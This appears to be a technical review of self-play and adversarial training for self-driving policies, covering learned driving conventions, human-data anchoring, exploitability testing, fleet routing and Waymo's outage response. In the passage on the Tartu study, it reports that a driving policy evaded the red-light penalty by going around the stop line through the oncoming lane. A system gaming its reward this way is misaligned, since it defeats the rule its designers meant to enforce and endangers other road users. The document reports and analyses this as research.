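Other researchers use different fast simulators, such as GPUDrive, which runs on graphics processors and takes its roads and starting positions from the Waymo recordings. PufferDrive can also use those recordings, and it has made self-play practical for small teams. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used it to simulate 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving, and complete training in 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. A simulator used in earlier work, which ran 2,000 steps a second, would have taken almost four months to simulate that many steps.

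These simulators are fast partly because they represent vehicles as boxes and lanes as lines. *Pictura* (Yin, 2026) and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) add camera-like views. In Gigaflow, pedestrians and cyclists move like very small cars, which makes them poor practice for meeting someone who can stop instantly or step sideways. *SHRED* (2026) gives pedestrians and cyclists their own ways of moving.

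In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach with PufferDrive and a detailed map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to use the policy on a real car. On one set of routes in CARLA, another of the three benchmarks, their policies scored about 30 out of 100, against Gigaflow's 93. Their networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, so more computing power may close part of the gap.

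Some failures came from the rewards. The penalty for running a red light applied when a car crossed the stop line, which covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the red-light violations the team inspected, the policy drove around the line through the oncoming lane.

The policy also failed at some overtaking manoeuvres. When it pulled out and met an oncoming car, both braked and then neither moved. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. They also set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road that should give way. With copies of the policy driving both cars, there were no collisions, but the main-road car yielded in 59% of cases. Hiding the give-way line from the cars changed who yielded in only one case. The copies had found a reliable way other than the traffic code to decide who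 goes first.

### Habits that people do not share

A convention can work perfectly within one group and fail when that group meets another. Suppose human drivers on a main road always go first and those on a side road wait, but a fleet trained by self-play has settled on the opposite convention.

| | Human driver on the side road | Self-driving car on the side road |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver on the main road | Main-road driver goes first | Both go |
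| Self-driving car on the main road | Both wait | Side-road car goes first |

Encounters fail whenever a human driver meets a self-driving car, and only then. If one vehicle in ten is self-driving and vehicles meet at random, 90% of a self-driving car's encounters fail, despite its perfect record in training. Only 10% of a human driver's encounters fail, so human drivers have little reason to change how they drive.

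Longer training does not solve the problem, because both conventions are Nash equilibria and earn the same reward, so nothing in the reward favours the human one. More practice with copies of itself only makes the policy more consistent. People may also adapt to the fleet in a way that leaves it worse off. Drivers who learn that these cars wait on the main road will start pulling out in front of them, and an observer could easily mistake this for exploitation of a cautious car.

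### A small amount of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues try to steer self-play towards human conventions with very little data. They first train a simple model to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then freeze this model, called the anchor, and run self-play with a penalty for departing from it:

training loss = ordinary self-play loss + λ × D(anchor, policy)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For one situation, D is the sum over actions of the anchor's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the anchor's probability to the policy's. If the anchor waits at a side road 90% of the time, a policy that waits 80% of the time has a divergence of 0.04, and one that waits 10% of the time has a divergence of 1.76. When two conventions earn equal rewards, even a weak penalty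 can determine which one the policy learns, which may be why so little data is enough.

Otherwise, the reward was only one point for reaching the destination and minus one for a collision or leaving the road. Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes, while all other road users repeated their recorded movements.

| Training | Recorded driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
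|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation only | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but the policy left the road more than twice as often, so the overall improvement is smaller. The scenes last nine seconds, so a rate of 0.7% means one at-fault collision in about 21 minutes of driving. That rate excludes collisions where a replayed driver hit the car from behind. The replayed drivers could not react, so the test shows whether the policy fits in with what people did, but not how people would drive once they were familiar with the car's behavior.

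Some of the driving data may also not be human, despite the paper's title. Cornelisse and colleagues imitated the Waymo car that recorded each scene, and Waymo's software may have been driving it in some of them. A policy trained to stay close to the imitated driving could therefore learn Waymo's caution along with human conventions.

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a stronger anchor, a large model of human driving trained on the full Waymo dataset. It rewards each agent for actions that people would probably take and penalizes divergence from the model. On a test of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, its policy scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for ordinary self-play and 0.766 for the best imitation model. A high score on this test is only indirect evidence that a policy would get along with human drivers.

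*TerraZero* (2026) objects that an earlier method of this kind ties the policy to recorded behaviour and stops self-play from exploring beyond it. This matters for exploitation because most recordings show how people treat other people. If drivers treat a self-driving car differently, a policy that copies a human driver's habits may need different habits.

Varied training partners are another remedy. Sisask and colleagues found that random reward weights do produce varied driving, up to a point. Cars with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only 19% of random pairs would include such a car. But cars with a weight of 0.25 on leaving the road avoided the edge just as well as those with a weight of 1. The variety also didn't teach the policy who has priority. All the agents shared one network, and none of their rewards depended on priority, so bold and timid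 agents could all follow the same odd convention. Partners from separately trained networks, or partners anchored to human driving, are more likely to reveal such a convention.

A designer can also reward the rule directly. Sisask and colleagues suggest a penalty for driving past a pedestrian who is waiting to cross, because their policy stopped for only 39% of those pedestrians. But they could not find a general formula for whether a car had properly given way, and they suggest learning such behaviour from human data.

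### Selfish cars that help everyone

Human-like conventions do not guarantee good traffic, because people's habits can include a social dilemma. In *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2025) asked whether self-interested cars can escape such a dilemma without any reward for helping others. They simulated a three-lane ring road one kilometre long, with self-driving cars making up 25%, 50% or 75% of the traffic. The self-driving cars learned only when to change lanes, while standard formulas controlled every car's following distance and the human drivers' lane changes.

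Each self-driving car's reward was its own speed minus a penalty for changing lanes. The cars learned to change lanes less often, gather in the same lanes and follow one another in groups, while human drivers moved towards the remaining lane. The road's peak flow rose by 90 to 130 vehicles per hour in each lane. Chen and colleagues call this collective rationality, meaning that agents who pursue their own interests end up cooperating.

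The gain largely follows from the gaps assumed between cars. The simulated self-driving cars keep 1 second behind one another but 1.25 seconds behind a human driver, and human drivers keep 1.5 seconds behind everyone. With equal numbers of each, the average gap is 1.31 seconds if they mix at random and 1.25 seconds if they separate completely. At 20 m/s, with cars five metres long, separating them makes room for about 96 more vehicles per hour in each lane, close to the measured gain.

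A car that joins a group can itself follow more closely, so it gives up nothing by joining. This suggests there was no dilemma to begin with. To show otherwise, Chen and colleagues would have to show that a car could gain at the others' expense by leaving its group, and that the cars stayed together anyway. They did not test this. They say the traffic has reached a Nash equilibrium when speeds and spacing stay steady for 20 seconds, but steady traffic can still contain cars that would gain by driving differently.

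Two other details weaken the claim that selfishness helps everyone. Chen and colleagues describe the lane-change penalty as accounting for the effect on surrounding traffic, so the reward was not purely selfish. They also count a scenario as a success if neither group's average speed falls by more than 4%, and some self-driving cars got slower.

Bottlenecks are a harder test because some cars have to let others in. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Interaction-Aware Cooperative Control Strategy for Alleviating Mixed Traffic Congestion*, simulated roads that lose a quarter or half of their lanes. They trained the self-driving cars centrally but had each one act on its own, and they combined each car's own reward with a reward for the average speed of all the self-driving cars. Training went best with a weight of 0.6 on the cars' own rewards. The cars cooperated less when that weight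 was 1, and a weight of 0 made it too hard to tell from the reward which car had done well.

In the milder bottleneck, the policy raised average speeds by 15% to 32% over all-human traffic in conditions it had not trained on, with no safety-critical events such as emergency braking. In the tighter one, it still raised speeds, but safety-critical events occurred, and with 30 vehicles their rate was 20%, the same as in all-human traffic. The shared reward counts only the self-driving cars' speed, so the policy could learn to help its own fleet while making human drivers worse off. The simulated human drivers followed fixed rules, so they could not learn to take advantage of cars that made room.

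### Neither a bully nor easily bullied

The same reward can make a policy too assertive or too timid, depending on the partners it trains with. In the game of chicken with a crash at −1,000 points, going has a higher expected score than yielding only against partners who yield more than 97% of the time. A policy that trains with partners who always get out of the way will learn to push ahead. If 5% of them fail to notice the car, it will learn to yield every time. A real car can start to go and then brake, so the switch would be less abrupt, but changing the share of inattentive partners is still a poor way to control how assertive a policy becomes.

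It is safer to set a high collision penalty for the policy that will drive the real car, and to use lower ones only for some of its partners. Separate penalties for making others brake hard and for delaying them discourage bullying. Waiting should also carry a penalty, so that the car doesn't yield too readily. Gigaflow suspends its small time penalty whenever a car is stationary, which makes agents more patient at red lights but also gives them less reason to avoid waiting for people who never let them in. A designer could suspend the penalty at red lights and keep it where the car has priority.

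The training partners should include some that have human-like habits, some that go whenever the car hesitates, some that wait too long and some that are not looking. Their proportions should come from local street data where possible. The designer should reserve a few kinds of partner for testing only.

The designer can't detect either failure from average reward. In chicken, the car that goes first gets 100 points and the other gets 20, so copies of a policy average 60 even if the bold ones always go first. The designer has to separate the results by which car had priority and what kind of partner it faced.

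| Measure during training | A policy that bullies | A policy that is easily bullied |
|---|---|---|
| Goes first without priority | Often | Almost never |
| Goes first with priority | Almost always | Rarely, if the partner pushes |
| Hard braking by partners | Frequent | Rare |
| Effect of more aggressive partners | More collisions and emergency stops | Longer waits and more blocked runs |
| Effect of more cautious partners | It gains time and they lose it | It still hesitates |

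If the problem is instead one of convention, the policy does well with its own copies but badly with a policy trained separately on the same rewards, even when both are set to drive cautiously. Testing the two together takes little effort and can reveal the problem before the car drives among people.

Good results in all these tests don't justify letting the learned policy drive without limits. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, says it trains by self-play but uses a separate safety layer to check each proposed path for collisions before the truck follows it. Such a layer can keep an aggressive policy from causing collisions, but it doesn't help a truck that never gets its turn to go.

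## Testing whether the policy can be exploited

A policy that did well against all its training partners may still have a weakness that none of them found. Its exploitability is how much more an opponent who knows the policy can gain than one who behaves ordinarily. Testers measure this by training an opponent to look for weaknesses in the policy.

### Searching for the best opponent

The tester first freezes the driving policy so that it stops learning. The car's responses are then a fixed part of the environment, and standard reinforcement learning can search for the opponent's best response. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, developed this method for games too large to solve exactly. Adapted to driving, the exploitability of a policy π is

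E(π) = max over σ of U(σ, π) − U(h, π).

Here σ is any way the opponent might behave, h is how people ordinarily behave, and U is the opponent's average payoff.

The baseline for ordinary behaviour should come from recordings of how people behave around human drivers. If everyone in a city already pushes in front of self-driving cars, a baseline recorded around those cars would include the exploitation, and E would be close to zero. The shorter cut-in gaps recorded in front of Waymo's cars therefore belong among the opponent's options, not in the baseline.

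Suppose a self-driving car has priority on a main road, three vehicles are following it, and a driver is waiting to pull out of a side road. The driver's payoff is minus their delay in seconds, with a very large penalty for a crash. The search finds a strategy in which the driver edges out early, makes the car brake and never crashes.

| Average delay per encounter | Ordinary driver | Trained opponent | Change |
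|---|---|---|---|
| Driver on the side road | 6.0 s | 1.5 s | −4.5 s |
| Self-driving car | 0.5 s | 4.0 s | +3.5 s |
| Three vehicles behind it, in total | 1.0 s | 9.0 s | +8.0 s |
| Everyone | 7.5 s | 14.5 s | +7.0 s |

The exploitability, E, is −1.5 − (−6.0), or 4.5 seconds. In saving that time, the opponent delays everyone else by a total of 11.5 seconds, with most of the delay falling on those behind the car. E would be the same if the opponent had saved 4.5 seconds by taking a gap without slowing anyone, so the tester needs to report all the delays.

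It also helps to repeat the search with a model of a human driver in place of the self-driving car. If an opponent can save 4.5 seconds against the self-driving car and 3 seconds against the human driver, only 1.5 seconds come from a weakness specific to the self-driving car.

A trained opponent may not find the best way to exploit a policy, so its gain is only a lower bound on how much the policy can be exploited. A high gain shows that the policy can be exploited, but a low one may mean that the search was poor. Timbers and colleagues compared their method with an older one in a version of two-player poker where they knew the largest possible gain. Against a player who chose at random, their method found 99% of that gain and the older one found 65%. The older method did better against a player who matched every bet, finding 99% compared with 69% for theirs. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026),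 a method for training large groups of agents, therefore trains three opponents in different ways and uses the one that gains most.

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) simplifies training by starting its exploiting agent as a copy of a policy that already plays the game. When testing a driving policy, at least one exploiting agent should start from a model of ordinary human behaviour, because that agent is more likely to find tricks that a person would find.

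### Wanting priority and wanting a crash

The opponent in the example wants to go first but would accept a long delay to avoid a collision. Most research on adversarial testing instead rewards the opponent for causing a collision. A car that can avoid crashing with that kind of opponent can still lose its turn to every road user who wants to go first.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, built an opponent with a dial. Its reward is

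sin α × (interference with the car) + cos α × (own progress) + terms for collisions and leaving the road.

When α is low, the opponent mostly pursues its own driving goals, but when α is high, it earns most of its reward by blocking the car, braking hard near it or bringing it to a stop. A crash subtracts one point from the opponent's reward at the two mildest of the five settings and adds one point at the other three.

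The rule-based car crashed in 2% and 0% of runs at the two mildest settings, and in 28%, 96% and 98% at the next three. The jump from 0% to 28% coincides with the change of sign, so the setting alters the opponent's objective as well as how strongly it pursues it. At the fourth setting, all three tested policies crashed in at least 96% of runs, so the test is useless for comparing them there.

### Keeping the test informative

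A simulated driver that tries to cause crashes can create collisions that no car could avoid. At 50 km/h, a car that reacts instantly and brakes at 8 m/s² still needs 12 metres to stop. If the simulated driver swings across its path eight metres ahead and leaves no room to steer around, testers learn nothing about the driving policy from the crash.

Training the policy on cases where every action ends in the same crash may do harm, because the policy can't learn which action was better. It may learn only to avoid being near other vehicles, by driving slowly or hanging back.

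Testers need to limit the manoeuvres they use to ones that are both realistic and avoidable. Neither condition guarantees the other, since a plausible lane change can leave the car no way to avoid a crash, and an avoidable manoeuvre may be one that no driver would make.

Three papers try to make the adversarial vehicles behave realistically. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) runs the same recorded traffic twice. The first run records the car's path. A prediction model then proposes several paths for a nearby vehicle, and the software scores each by multiplying its plausibility, its chance of hitting the car and its smoothness. An implausible path therefore scores badly even if it would certainly cause a crash. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) makes only a few vehicles adversarial, leaves the rest driving normally, and screens out impossible jumps and overlaps. *RCG* (2025) bases its adversaries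 on the patterns of real crashes, arguing that adversaries in earlier methods often behaved unrealistically because those methods focused too heavily on near-collisions.

To keep crashes avoidable, *FREA* (2024) proposed that the adversary should never push the car into a state from which even the best possible policy would crash. Nobody has the best possible policy, so testers have to estimate which states these are. *SaFeR* (2026) points out that an estimate based on how one fixed policy drives covers only some of the states from which a crash can be avoided.

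*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang et al., 2026) uses physics instead. It takes the RSS distance formulas, sets the reaction time to zero and assumes the hardest possible braking, then allows for steering. Its adversary looks for situations where a crash is physically avoidable but the tested car is likely to crash anyway. Averaged over eight kinds of encounter, it made three simple learned controllers crash in 89% of runs, compared with 83% for the best earlier method. Those controllers are easy to defeat because they receive only four numbers, one of which indicates whether a vehicle is in front. In a separate test of seven driving systems on left turns, crash rates ranged from 11% for the CARLA simulator's autopilot to 88% for one of the simple controllers.

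Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, had an expert program drive each scenario and counted it as solvable if the program avoided a collision and completed at least 85% of the route. They then retrained the scenario generator to prefer solvable cases, which cut the number of unsolvable ones from 606 to 20. The scenarios stayed about as dangerous, with the average shortest time to collision still 0.58 seconds. However, the expert program knows exactly where every other vehicle will go, so some "solvable" cases may require foresight that no real car has.

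### Safer, or only more timid?

In closed-loop adversarial training, an adversary repeatedly searches for weaknesses in the current policy, which then learns from the resulting scenes. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) formulates this as a max–min problem, in which the policy maximises its reward against the feasible adversary that reduces that reward the most.

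Mei and colleagues trained policies on 382 scenes from the Waymo recordings and tested them on 98 others.

| Training | Crashes, ordinary traffic | Route completed, ordinary traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic | Route completed, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| Unrestricted adversary | 16.0% | 75.7% | 35.8% | 67.7% |
| Solvable cases only | 14.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% | 70.1% |
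| Solvable cases, chosen to match the policy's weaknesses | 11.8% | 79.3% | 31.4% | 71.7% |

The policies that crashed less also got further, so adversarial training did not simply teach them to hold back. Even training against the unrestricted adversary improved progress, although Mei and colleagues warn that unsolvable cases make a policy overly conservative. Perhaps too few cases were unsolvable to matter, since about 96% of those the unrestricted adversary generated could be solved. The nine-second scenes were also too short to show whether a car would wait a minute at a junction.

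Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned one of their simple controllers on avoidable crashes. Its collision rate on dangerous scenes from routes it had not trained on fell from 85% to 7%. An overall score that combines safety, function and etiquette rose from 0.525 to 0.898, but such a score can rise through improved safety alone. Every test scene was dangerous, so the test did not measure how the controller behaves in ordinary traffic.

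Near misses can provide training cases in which the crash was certainly avoidable. They are about a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated testing, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026). A team led by the university trained a policy on near misses and crashes, and reported a 90% improvement in safety at its test track. That figure does not cover delay or lost priority. Henry Liu, who directs the track, describes a "seesaw problem", in which training that fixes one fault later produces another, so the tester should train new opponents after each fix as well as rerun the old ones.

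The new opponents should include some whose only goal is to gain priority. A policy that has learned to brake whenever someone swerves towards it may crash less, but it has also become easier for other drivers to force it to yield.

### Simulated pedestrians

CARLA's standard pedestrian, the AI walker, follows simple programmed rules. It can hesitate or abandon a crossing, but it does not become impatient or take an approaching car's speed into account when choosing a gap. A car tested against it may meet few of the behaviours that make real pedestrians hard to handle.

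*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement pedestrian model trained by reinforcement learning and given human limits. The simulated pedestrian perceives at most two approaching vehicles per lane, misjudges their distance slightly, reconsiders its action every 0.3 seconds and takes about a third of a second to start changing its movement. It can stop, walk, run or step back. It earns points for getting across and loses them for time, effort, near misses and collisions.

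After this training, the simulated pedestrian showed ten behaviours known from studies of real pedestrians. For example, it hesitated more in dense traffic, set off sooner when a car stopped further away and, after a long wait, accepted a gap it had earlier refused. It was hit in 7.5% of crossings, compared with 23.3% for the AI walker. Even the lower rate is far above that on real streets, and the comparison with people mostly concerns the direction of each effect, not its exact size.

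The pedestrian model was originally trained among cars that did not yield. When Wang and colleagues retrained it in slower, lighter traffic that yielded more, it hesitated less, ran less and crossed more directly. The slower, lighter traffic alone might have caused some of that change, but the experiment suggests a useful test of a driving policy: retraining the pedestrian model against the frozen policy and measuring how much time it gains.

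In the model's reward, a collision is as bad as ten minutes of waiting, but the pedestrians in Soni and Fox's experiment behaved as if it were as bad as three seconds of waiting, so the tester should try several values. The model also has no information about which cars are self-driving, which it would need to represent people who treat those cars differently.

*Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (Pu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the moments just before a possible collision. The team first trained a simulated driver and pedestrian on 336 dangerous encounters that drones had filmed at real intersections. They then trained the pair further in the CARLA simulator, where the two took over from the standard controls whenever a collision was less than five seconds away. Finally, the team used them to generate 198,157 encounters at two locations.

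The simulated paths differed from real ones by an average of seven centimetres, and the evasive movements were indistinguishable from real ones in a Turing test. Like real pedestrians, the simulated pedestrians yielded more often when the vehicle was closer or faster. These encounters are useful for testing whether a car handles danger properly, but less useful for measuring exploitation, because the simulated pedestrians learned how people escape from a vehicle, not how they take advantage of one.

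### Measures to read together

A policy can do well on any single measure by driving badly in another way.

| Measure | How a policy can score well by driving badly | Where the fault shows |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | It stops for everyone | Priority lost, delay |
| Priority lost when the car had right of way | It keeps going until others give up | Collisions, hard braking by others |
| The car's own delay | It pushes in when it should wait | Others' delay and hard braking |
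| Hard braking | It creeps everywhere | Delay to the car and those behind |
| Deadlocks | It always backs off first | Priority lost |

The target for lost priority is above zero, because the car must still brake for someone who steps out without right of way. A low E doesn't guarantee good driving, because an opponent would also have little to gain against a car that never yielded.

In tests by Guo and colleagues, for example, one learned policy never crashed at the two mildest settings, but it completed its task in only 62% and 46% of runs. The rule-based car completed 98% and 100%, and crashed in 2% of runs at one of those settings. Judged on collisions alone, the learned policy would look slightly better. Guo and colleagues also count "decision failures", in which the car does not yield to an opponent who has entered the junction first, but a car that yielded to everybody would have none.

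### What people learn over months

Each learned opponent in *Mean-Field Diffuser* trained on 50,000 runs. A commuter with one contested encounter every working day would need about 200 years to have as many. People learn from far fewer examples, though, and from one another. Timbers and colleagues suggest judging a policy partly by how much training an opponent needs to beat it. For a driving policy, this measure can help rank weaknesses, but it can't predict when the public will discover them.

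Simulation also can't show how many people would use a trick once they knew it. The simulated opponent pursues whatever reward the tester wrote down, but real people may feel guilty, lose interest after a week, or start pushing in because everyone else does. They may also change their route or start crossing at a different place, which alters the encounters.

Street recordings can fill part of this gap. In the side-road example, the tester could measure each month how much time real drivers save at the same junctions compared with the six-second baseline. If the saving grows from one second to three while traffic and the car's software stay the same, drivers are probably learning the trick that saved the trained opponent 4.5 seconds.

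## Coordinating a fleet without worsening traffic

A company with hundreds of self-driving cars in one city decides which roads they take, how much space they leave to the vehicle ahead and what they do when something unexpected happens. A choice that is harmless for one car can slow traffic across a whole district when every car in the fleet makes it.

### Two roads and a hundred cars

Suppose 100 drivers travel from a suburb to the city centre every morning. Road A is long and takes 60 minutes regardless of traffic. Road B is short but narrow, and takes 0.6 minutes for every car on it. With fewer than 100 cars, B is faster than A, so anyone on A has a reason to switch. All 100 drivers end up on B, and everyone takes 60 minutes.

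This is a Wardrop equilibrium, which the transport researcher John Wardrop described in 1952. No driver can save time by switching routes while everyone else keeps theirs, so it is a Nash equilibrium of a congestion game, in which the travel time on each route depends on how many drivers choose it.

If 50 drivers took each road, those on A would still take 60 minutes, but those on B would take 30. The average would be 45 minutes, the lowest possible. The price of anarchy is the average at the equilibrium divided by the lowest possible average, here 60/45, or 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that this ratio can't exceed 4/3 on any network where travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, so this example is the worst case.

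Now let a company own 30 of the cars. The 70 human drivers stay on B as long as it is faster. If the company sends k cars by road A, B takes 60 − 0.6k minutes, and the fleet's riders spend a total of

60k + (30 − k)(60 − 0.6k) = 1,800 − 18k + 0.6k² minutes.

This is lowest at k = 15.

| What the fleet does | Fleet cars on A | Fleet riders' average | Human drivers | Everyone's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
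| Each car takes the faster road | 0 | 60 min | 60 min | 60 min |
| Serves its own riders as a group | 15 | 55.5 min | 51 min | 52.4 min |
| Serves everyone | 30 | 60 min | 42 min | 47.4 min |

The company has a selfish reason to use road A, because every car it moves there speeds up its other cars on road B. The human drivers still gain twice as much as the fleet's riders.

### Why riders would leave

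When the fleet serves everyone, a rider it sends along A takes 60 minutes. If that rider drove on B instead, B would have 71 cars and the trip would take 42.6 minutes. B slows down as more riders leave the fleet, but it stays faster than A until almost all of A's riders have left. Each remaining rider on A therefore has the same reason to leave, and eventually everyone's trip takes 60 minutes again.

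The fleet that serves its own riders has a milder version of the problem. Its riders average 55.5 minutes, and a rider who switched to driving would save about four minutes. The company can rotate the slow trips so that nobody always gets road A, but only a lower fare or some other benefit makes up for the extra time.

A toll changes the incentive for everyone. With 50 cars on B, each one adds 0.6 minutes to every other car's trip, or about 30 minutes in total. If the city charges each driver on B the value of 30 minutes, the 30-minute trip plus the toll is equivalent to the trip on A, and the even split becomes an equilibrium. The toll cancels out the value of the time saved on B, so nobody is better off until the city returns the revenue. Shared equally among all 100 people, the revenue is worth 15 minutes to each. However, people value money differently, and those who can't afford the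 toll will take road A every day.

The city could instead pay the company to send more cars by road A. Going from 15 cars to 30 adds 135 minutes in total to the fleet riders' trips and saves the human drivers 630 minutes. Any payment worth more than the riders' lost time and less than the drivers' saved time leaves both groups better off, as long as the human drivers fund it and the riders receive it. Ordering the company to use road A would have the same immediate effect on traffic, but would give its riders a reason to leave. All these remedies become less effective if a faster road B attracts new traffic. If 30 people who used to take the train start driving on road B, the trip takes 60 minutes again.

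### Simulated fleets on real street networks

Human drivers gain from the fleet in the example because it takes cars off the crowded road, but in simulations of real towns they have mostly been slightly worse off. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,200 drivers in Csömör, a small town in Hungary, who each made the same trip every day and chose among three routes. After 1,000 simulated days, self-driving cars replaced 377 of the drivers and learned which routes to take by trial and error. The remaining human drivers kept to their habits for the next 3,000 days and then adapted for another 2,000.

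The researchers gave the cars a different aim in each simulation. The table shows the change in average travel time, where a positive number means the trip took less time.

| The cars' aim | Self-driving cars | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: own time | +4.6% | −0.7% | +1.0% |
| Collaborative: own and other self-driving cars' time | +4.3% | −0.7% | +0.9% |
| Social: own and everyone's time | +4.2% | −0.7% | +0.9% |
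| Competitive: own time, and delay to humans | +4.6% | −0.8% | +0.9% |
| Altruistic: everyone's time | −23.1% | +0.3% | −7.1% |
| Malicious: delay to humans | −36.3% | −5.4% | −15.1% |

The cars with the first four aims filled the best routes, and some human drivers moved to worse ones. The losses are tiny, since 0.7% of a five-minute trip is about two seconds. Each figure also averages only three runs.

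The altruistic cars made traffic worse, although they were rewarded only for reducing the average travel time of everyone who set off within about five minutes of them. One car's route hardly changes that average, so the cars probably couldn't learn which of their choices had helped. This may also explain why the social cars behaved almost exactly like the selfish ones.

Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, gave each car a more informative signal. They ran each simulated day again without that car and added up how much time everyone else saved. This is the car's marginal cost, the same quantity that set the toll on road B. The car's reward was

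−(own travel time) − β × (marginal cost),

where β is the weight on other people's time.

They tested this on the street networks of Ingolstadt in Germany, with 1,035 vehicles, and Provins in France, with 523. In both towns, selfish cars shortened their own trips and lengthened those of human drivers at every fleet share tested. When 40% of the vehicles in Ingolstadt drove themselves, the results were:

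| β | Self-driving cars | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | +3.7% | −1.7% | +0.5% |
| 0.1 | +3.8% | −1.1% | +0.9% |
| 0.2 | about +2.5% | about −1.0% | about +0.4% |

Giving a small weight to other people's time in the self-driving cars' routing removed about a third of the human drivers' loss, though they were still worse off than before the cars arrived. Psarou and colleagues also write that the self-driving cars themselves did better, but that gain is 0.05 percentage points, and results varied between runs by about 0.7. It is safer to conclude that the change did the cars no measurable harm.

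In theory, the weight β should be 1, so that the car counts everyone's time equally, as the toll does. But in Ingolstadt, total travel time was longer at 0.2 than at 0.1. The marginal cost adds up small changes for a thousand vehicles, many of them probably simulation artifacts, and a larger weight may make that noise count for more than the car's own travel time. The right weight for a real city would therefore have to come from trials rather than the formula.

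Considerate cars can also lose out to selfish ones in the same fleet. To save computing time, Psarou and colleagues tried applying the social reward only to the 10% of self-driving cars whose routes affected traffic most. Those cars' trips became 0.2% longer, while the selfish cars' trips became 4.2% shorter. When the researchers chose the 10% at random, the gap was much smaller, with trips 3.5% shorter for the considerate cars and 3.8% shorter for the selfish ones. The burden of being considerate thus seems to fall on the few riders whose routes most affect others, and they would be the first to leave. The human drivers in this study could not change their routes, so it didn't test whether they would move onto the roads that considerate cars left free.

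### Smoothing stop-and-go waves

A fleet can also affect traffic through the way its cars follow others. On a busy road, one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little later and harder, and so on until someone several cars back stops. This starts a stop-and-go wave that travels backwards along the road, even without a crash or roadworks.

In 2018, Raphael Stern, Daniel Work and colleagues published an experiment in which about 20 people drove around a circular track in Arizona. Stop-and-go waves formed even though nothing blocked the track. When one automated car held a steady speed close to the average, the waves faded and total fuel use fell by up to 40%. But the track had only one lane, so other drivers couldn't cut into the gap ahead of the automated car, as they can on a multi-lane road.

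The CIRCLES research consortium tried the idea in November 2022 with 100 cars in morning traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. People steered the cars while modified cruise control set the speed, so the cars were not self-driving. In 2025, members of the team reported a trend towards 15% to 20% lower energy use around the controlled cars, and smaller variations in speed. They estimated this from roadside video and cautioned that precise measurement was difficult. Traffic also differs from one morning to the next, so the energy figure is less certain than the one from the track. It also does not show that anyone arrived sooner.

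A car needs room ahead of it to smooth a stop-and-go wave. Suppose the traffic ahead moves at 10 m/s for 20 seconds and then stands still for 20 seconds. A car that travels at a constant 5 m/s lets the gap grow by 100 metres and then shrink back. Drivers in the next lane will want that space. If each vehicle occupies about 15 metres of road, every driver who moves in delays the smoothing car and everyone behind it by about three seconds, so ten of them add half a minute.

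Traffic in the lane those drivers left gains a similar amount of time, so most of the delay is offset unless the lane changes start new waves. The smoothing car's passengers get a gentler ride, but much of the fuel saving goes to the people behind them. As on road A, riders accept a delay that benefits strangers, but here it is small enough for a modest discount or toll credit to compensate them. A long gap also lengthens the queue behind it, which may then block an exit further back. The CIRCLES team limited the gaps its learned controller could leave and included the fuel use of the cars behind in the controller's training reward.

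### The December power outage

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it could go. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the worker advises the car but does not drive it.

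Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The cars had little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at the junctions. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of those stops.

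People had to retrieve the cars in the other cases, which numbered at least 63 according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA). Its summary lists over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, and some cars stopped more than once. Waymo also points out that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. The company has not published how long its cars blocked traffic, so the count gives only a rough idea of the harm.

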